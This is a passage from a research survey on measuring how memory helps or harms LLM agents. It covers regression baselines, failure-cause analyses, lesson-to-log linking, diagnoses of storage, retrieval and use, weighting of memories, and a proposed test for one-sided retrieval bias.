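Gain and Regression measure these two effects separately. Lee and colleagues first run the agent three times on each task without memory, and call the task solved if at least two runs succeed. Then they run it three times with memory. Gain is the success rate of the runs with memory on unsolved tasks, and Regression is their failure rate on solved ones.

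With five invented tasks, the results might look like this:

| Task | Successes without memory | Reference | Successes with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a batch of files | 3 of 3 | Solved | 3 of 3 |
| Book a meeting room | 3 of 3 | Solved | 1 of 3 |
| Refund an order | 2 of 3 | Solved | 3 of 3 |
| Move a customer database | 0 of 3 | Unsolved | 3 of 3 |
| Match two invoices | 1 of 3 | Unsolved | 2 of 3 |

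Memory raises the success rate from 9 of 15 runs (60%) to 12 of 15 (80%). It fixes 5 of the 6 runs that failed without it (a Gain of 83%) but causes 2 of the 9 that had succeeded to fail (a Regression of 22%). Both of these new failures are in booking a room, which the agent always managed without memory.

Some Regression would appear even if memory had no effect. The refund task counts as solved although the agent failed it once. If the agent's real success rate on that task is two-thirds, and it never fails the other two solved tasks, rerunning all three tasks without memory would give an average Regression of 11%.

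In Lee and colleagues' tests, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had already solved when they reran it without memory. It failed 6.5% with lessons in its prompt, and 4.5% when those lessons were linked to the runs they came from. Lessons therefore reduced failures on solved tasks, but without the rerun as a baseline, the 6.5% would look like damage done by memory. The three existing memory systems in the comparison did about as badly as the rerun, or worse.

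Memory can do harm even when Regression is below the floor. It can make an agent more reliable on tasks it would otherwise solve two times out of three, which lowers Regression, and still mislead it on a task it would otherwise always solve. In the invented table, memory does both.

### What went wrong in 355 failures

To find such harm, Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases from five memory systems in which an agent failed a task with memory but had solved it in all three runs without memory. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task, found the first divergence that led to the failure, and chose one of five causes. It could choose memory as the cause only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored item, or if the agent departed from the successful run by following steps from a stored item.

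| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 | The task was to look at a vase under a lamp. According to a stored rule, it was enough for the vase to be next to the lit lamp, but the agent had to hold it. |
| The item was sound but didn't cover this task | 41 | A lesson about replying to texted questions led the agent to send a confirmation that nobody wanted. |
| The agent misread an item that did apply | 45 | A lesson explained that the items in an order can change only once. The agent inferred that the address can change repeatedly. |
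| The agent followed a sound item and passed over a better one | 28 | The agent used a contact search that returns five results by default and missed a sixth friend. Another rule recommended reading every page. |
| No link to memory | 171 | The agent topped up a payment account before sending money, which no rule suggested. |

The first four causes make up 52% of the cases. The other 48% can be explained without memory. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 73% chance of solving a task three times in a row, and it will still fail one later run in ten.

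The 52% could be too high or too low, because a stored item can influence an agent that never mentions it, and an agent can mention an item and then fail for another reason. Lee and colleagues caution that the labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, which may differ from what produced the outcome.

### Linking lessons to their source

In one of the runs the vase rule was based on, the lamp was already on with a pencil beside it, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. An agent with access to that run's log could have seen that the rule was wrong.

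WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues, lets an agent trace the lessons in its memory back to the runs they came from. For each past run, a model writes an analysis of why the run succeeded or failed, and up to three lessons. Each lesson comes with the conditions under which it applies and with links to the analysis and the full log. The agent starts a new task with all the lessons in its prompt, and can open or search the linked files. The agent is instructed to do so when a lesson lacks a detail it needs, comes from a failed run or contradicts another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

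Across eight test sets, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with links. Using links cost 17% more per task than using lessons alone. Failures that the judge attributed to wrong or out-of-scope items fell from 26 to 13. Lee and colleagues studied the effect of links more closely in three simulated worlds. When the agent opened a past run after hitting a problem, it scored 10.4 points higher than with lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher when it opened one as a precaution. However, the agent decided when to look, so these runs may differ in other ways.

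Access to the logs may not explain the whole improvement, because the agent without logs also lacked the instruction to check the lessons. Agents with WikiTrace did better even in runs where they opened no logs, and in those runs they reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Perhaps the instruction made them more selective. Testing an agent with the instruction but no logs would show how much of the 3.2-point improvement comes from doubting lessons rather than checking them in the logs.

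*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from returning to the source. It compared memory systems with plain retrieval, which returns passages from the raw history. On one set of questions about past conversations, plain retrieval answered 77.6% correctly and a memory system called SimpleMem answered 73.6%. SimpleMem lost 12.0 points on questions that plain retrieval got right, which implies that it gained 8.0 points on others. When SimpleMem also searched the raw history, the loss shrank to 5.2 points and its accuracy rose to 82.8%.

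### Writing, retrieval or use

Even when memory clearly caused a failure, developers still have to find which part of the system to fix. *MemTrace* (2026) notes that an agent without memory usually fails because of something in the current run, but a memory error may start with a faulty update or deletion many sessions earlier. It uses a graph of which operations read, changed or overwrote each memory, so that a developer can work backward from a wrong answer.

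*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared the stages by combining three ways of writing memories with three ways of retrieving them. GPT-5 mini answered 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, with five memories in its prompt each time. One of the retrieval methods, hybrid search, pooled results from similarity and keyword search and had GPT-5.2 pick the best five.

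| What the store holds | Similarity search | Keyword search | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pieces of conversation | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Judge models then sorted the wrong answers. If no retrieved memory held enough information, they counted a retrieval failure, which happened on 11% to 46% of questions. If at least one relevant memory was in the prompt, they counted a failure of use, which happened on 4% to 8%. In about 1% of cases or fewer, the answer contradicted the memories.

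Yuan and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters much more than writing, but this conclusion depends heavily on including keyword search, which did badly. Switching from similarity search to hybrid search gained only 3 to 5 points, while the choice of what to store made a difference of almost 8 points with either method. The count of retrieval failures also includes cases where the necessary detail was already missing from the store, so some of them are writing failures.

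*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how to separate such losses. An agent has to predict whether project 1 is finished, whether the audit for project 2 is valid, and whether a joint release can go ahead, which requires both. The first two facts are independent, and each is true half the time. A mistake about either project adds 1/4 to the loss, and a mistake about the release adds 1/2. An agent with no history has an average loss of 3/8 even if it guesses as well as possible, while one with the full history has no loss.

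Suppose the store keeps only the fact about project 1. The best possible agent now loses 1/4, so incomplete storage has cut the possible saving from 3/8 to 1/8. If the actual agent falls back on a default plan whenever a fact is missing, it still loses 3/8 and misses the remaining saving too. An ordinary test would show only that memory didn't help, but better storage would fix two-thirds of the loss and better use of partial information would fix the rest.

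### One wrong answer, checked step by step

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, built test cases that make it easier to locate a fault. Each case plants known information in memory and then asks a question that depends on it. If the answer is wrong, a judge model goes through four checks in order:

1. Is there any trace of the information in the store? If not, it is a storage failure.
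2. Did the important details survive? If not, it is a summary failure.
3. Did the search return the memory? If not, it is a retrieval failure.
4. Did the model use the memory correctly? If not, it is a reasoning failure.

In one case, the system reads that a man called Thorne starts building clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. Later, somebody asks whether he will start one today, when his motivation is 5. The right answer is no, but the model answers that he probably won't start a full build, though he might tinker.

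The store has a memory that Thorne builds clockwork figures, so the case passes the first check. It fails the second because the threshold is gone, and only a note remains about a chart on his wall with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes. This is a summary failure, and better retrieval could not have corrected it. In another case, Marek gives a carved coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. This case is a reasoning failure, because the search returned the memory with the threshold intact, but the model still answered "Probably — but not guaranteed" to a question from a friend of eight years.

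The four memory systems failed in different ways. StructMem, which stores information as a graph of connected facts, did well on chains of facts but badly when a question needed several separate preferences. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. Garg and colleagues also tested a store that kept every conversation word for word, which rules out storage and summary failures. It did best on conditional facts like Thorne's threshold and worst when the agent had to gather facts from several places.

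The judge agreed with people on 98.4% of 364 classifications. But neither the judge nor the people classified any of the 364 as a reasoning failure, so the figure doesn't show how well the judge recognizes the misuse of a good memory.

### Too much influence or too little

A model can also use a correct memory in the right place and give it the wrong weight. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*, tested this by splitting memories into single statements and assigning each a proper level of influence for the question at hand. A statement should leave no mark on the answer (0), support part of it (1), or determine a main conclusion (2). A judge model then rates how much influence each statement actually had. Overuse O is the total number of levels by which statements exceeded their proper influence, underuse U is the total shortfall, and the score for the answer is

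0.5^(O + U)

Suppose a user asks for a quick dinner idea. The agent's memory records that the user has a peanut allergy, likes Thai food, and works as an accountant. The allergy should determine the answer, the preference for Thai food should support it, and the job should not affect it. The agent suggests Thai peanut noodles as a treat after a day of spreadsheets. It underused the allergy by two levels and overused the food preference and the job by one level each. These errors total four levels, so the score is 0.5^4, or about 6%.

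GPT-5.6 Sol did best of nine models on 1,500 such tests, but it gave every statement the right influence in only 28.4% of its answers. It overused at least one statement in 53% of answers and underused at least one in 36%. Every other model except the small Qwen3 8B also overused statements more often than it underused them. The models answered without extended reasoning, so they might do better with it.

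The judge inferred influence from the text of the answer. For training, Cao and colleagues measured it more directly. They removed a statement from the prompt, kept the answer fixed, and recalculated the probability of each token in the answer. The influence is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities with and without the statement. This is similar to PlugMem's information gain, but it uses the answer the model gave, so it doesn't require knowing the correct one.

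If a record of a past success raises the probability that the model writes a tool's name from 20% to 60%, the record's influence is log(3), or about 1.1. A developer with access to the model's probabilities could apply this measure to episodes to see which retrieved records made the agent's choice more likely.

### What tests of fact recall miss

None of these methods would detect a one-sided sample. Suppose a backup tool often fails, and an agent deciding whether to test it before using it retrieves five records of backups that worked. Every record is true and relevant, so Yuan and colleagues' judges would find perfect retrieval, and all five records would pass the checks in MemFail. Each record also deserves a little influence and gets it, as MemCalib would require. Lee and colleagues' list of causes doesn't cover this case either, because each cause is a fault in a particular item, while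 this mistake comes from missing records of failures.

Questions about facts can't reveal the problem because the answer usually depends on one record, or on a few that fit together. To give the date of someone's wedding, for example, the agent only needs to find the record that contains it, no matter how many others it leaves out. Many of these questions are also easy to answer by searching the history directly. He et al. found that a very simple keyword search scored over 50% on some memory tests.

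The closest existing test comes from MemFail. In three separate conversations, a user mentions liking fedoras, then beanies, then bucket hats, and later asks which hats to pack for a trip with mixed weather. An agent that retrieves only one of these records gives an incomplete answer. But the records don't contradict each other, whereas a missed record of a failure would have changed the agent's view of the successes. The Retrieval Bias Index measures how one-sided a retrieved sample is, but not whether that changed what the agent did.

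### Why a model is a weak judge of causes

A developer could give a judge model the full history and ask whether one-sided memories caused an error, but current evidence suggests the answer wouldn't be reliable. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on failed agent runs where the faulty step was known. With a plain prompt, the models identified the step in 2% to 4% of cases and the type of failure in 18% to 21%. A more structured method raised these figures to about 30% and 44%. Newer judges are probably better, and Lee and colleagues made the task easier by supplying a successful run for comparison.

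Judges also agree less when a question is about cause. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 label why an agent opened a past run, and the two models' agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was only 0.46 when they labeled what the run contributed to the agent's next actions. The judge in MemCalib matched a person on 96.7% of 150 labels, but it had criteria for each statement and only had to compare the answer with those criteria.

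A judge told which answer used memory may look for signs of the memory's influence. *ConMem* (2026) addresses this by producing two answers to the same question, one with a memory and one without, and having one judge rate their quality without being told which is which. Because two answers can also differ by chance, it separately assesses whether the memory caused any difference.

Changing the memory and running the agent again can test what caused an error without asking a judge. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for agents that search for documents. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, keeps all earlier steps the same, and lets the agent continue. The paper attributes any later difference to the deleted document. This conclusion is too strong if the agent's behaviour varies by chance, so the unchanged run should also be repeated.

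Simply comparing runs that retrieved a record with runs that didn't would be misleading, because a task's difficulty affects both what the agent retrieves and whether it succeeds, as *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) explains. The same paper notes that deleting a memory the search never returns changes nothing, so a deletion test makes the memory look worthless even if retrieving it would have prevented the error. Selective recall mostly involves such memories, so a test for it has to give the agent the missing records.

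### A test for the bias itself

Suppose an agent has to move a database with either tool A or tool B, which cost the same. Tool A works 60% of the time. The documentation gives tool B's success rate, which is 80% in half the tasks and 40% in the other half, so each tool is the better choice half the time. The agent also sees five past episodes with tool A, in which only the share of failures varies from task to task.

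A sensible agent with no other information could estimate tool A's success rate from s successes and f failures as (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), the formula that Zhou and colleagues used for outdated records. It would then choose as follows:

| Episodes with tool A | Estimated success rate | Choice when B works 80% of the time | Choice when B works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 86% | A (wrong) | A (right) |
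| 3 successes, 2 failures | 57% | B (right) | A (right) |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 29% | B (right) | B (wrong) |

The agent makes mistakes with both one-sided samples even though it reasons well. To test whether its reasoning adds its own bias, the researchers would rerun every condition with tool A's full record of 60 successes in 100 attempts in the prompt. The five episodes should then make almost no difference.

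Everything else has to stay the same. The store is frozen, so no run can affect the next. The successful and failed episodes come from similar tasks and have the same length, and the program shuffles their order in every run. The number of episodes stays at five because the number alone can affect the result. In a test in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent gave the correct answer, 50, when it had one to eight remembered examples, but with twelve or more it copied an operation from them and answered 100.

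Two further conditions show what the agent does without relevant episodes. In one it has no memory, and in the other it gets five irrelevant records of the same length. The irrelevant records show the effect of extra text alone, as the irrelevant notes do in Nakayashiki's experiment with swapped lessons.

To test the effect of age, the researchers would use the sample with three successes and two failures and change only the dates. In one version, the failures happened last week and the successes a year ago. In the other, these dates are swapped. The researchers would state in the prompt that the tool hasn't changed over that year, so the dates shouldn't affect the choice.

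The researchers record which tool the agent chooses, whether it first does a trial run on a copy of the database, and how likely it thinks the move is to succeed. They ask for the probability in a separate copy of the run, because the question itself might make the agent more careful. They measure calibration by comparing the agent's answers for tool A with the actual success rate of 60%.

Tracing an error to memory takes many runs, because an agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of coding runs under identical conditions, with the model's randomness setting at zero, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still changed between pass and fail. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that an agent's score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run a researcher picks. *Identical Runs, Different Results*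 (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task benchmark in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs and a 1-point improvement about 36, since halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. The database test would need about 680 independent choices per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong choices from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated runs of the same task add less information than new tasks because their results are not independent.

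If the agent makes the mistakes listed in the table but chooses correctly once it sees the full record, it is treating the retrieved episodes as a fair sample. Fairer retrieval or adding the counts to the prompt would help. If it still makes the mistakes with the full record, the bias is at least partly in how the model weighs examples against numbers, and adding the counts won't be enough.

If irrelevant records change the agent's choices as much as real ones do, the cause is the extra text in the prompt and has little to do with what the agent remembers. If the records' dates affect its choices, the model favours recent evidence even when it has no reason to. Because the records appear in random order, researchers can check separately whether the last record in the list has more influence than the first.

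The three measures may not change together. An agent that sees five successes might become more confident and still do its trial run, in which case its reports are misleading but its actions are safe. It might also skip the trial run without becoming more confident, which would suggest that it copies the successful episodes rather than treating them as evidence about the tool. If no measure changes in any condition, and the test was large enough to detect a difference, one-sided samples probably don't explain the agent's errors on tasks like this one.

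The same approach works for a single error in a real system if the logs include what the agent retrieved and the store still has the failures. A developer can replay the task 20 times with the original records and 20 times with a fair sample from the full history. If the agent fails 14 times with the original records and 5 times with the fair sample, the selection of records raised its failure rate from about 25% to about 70%. The developer still can't know whether the original failure would have happened anyway.
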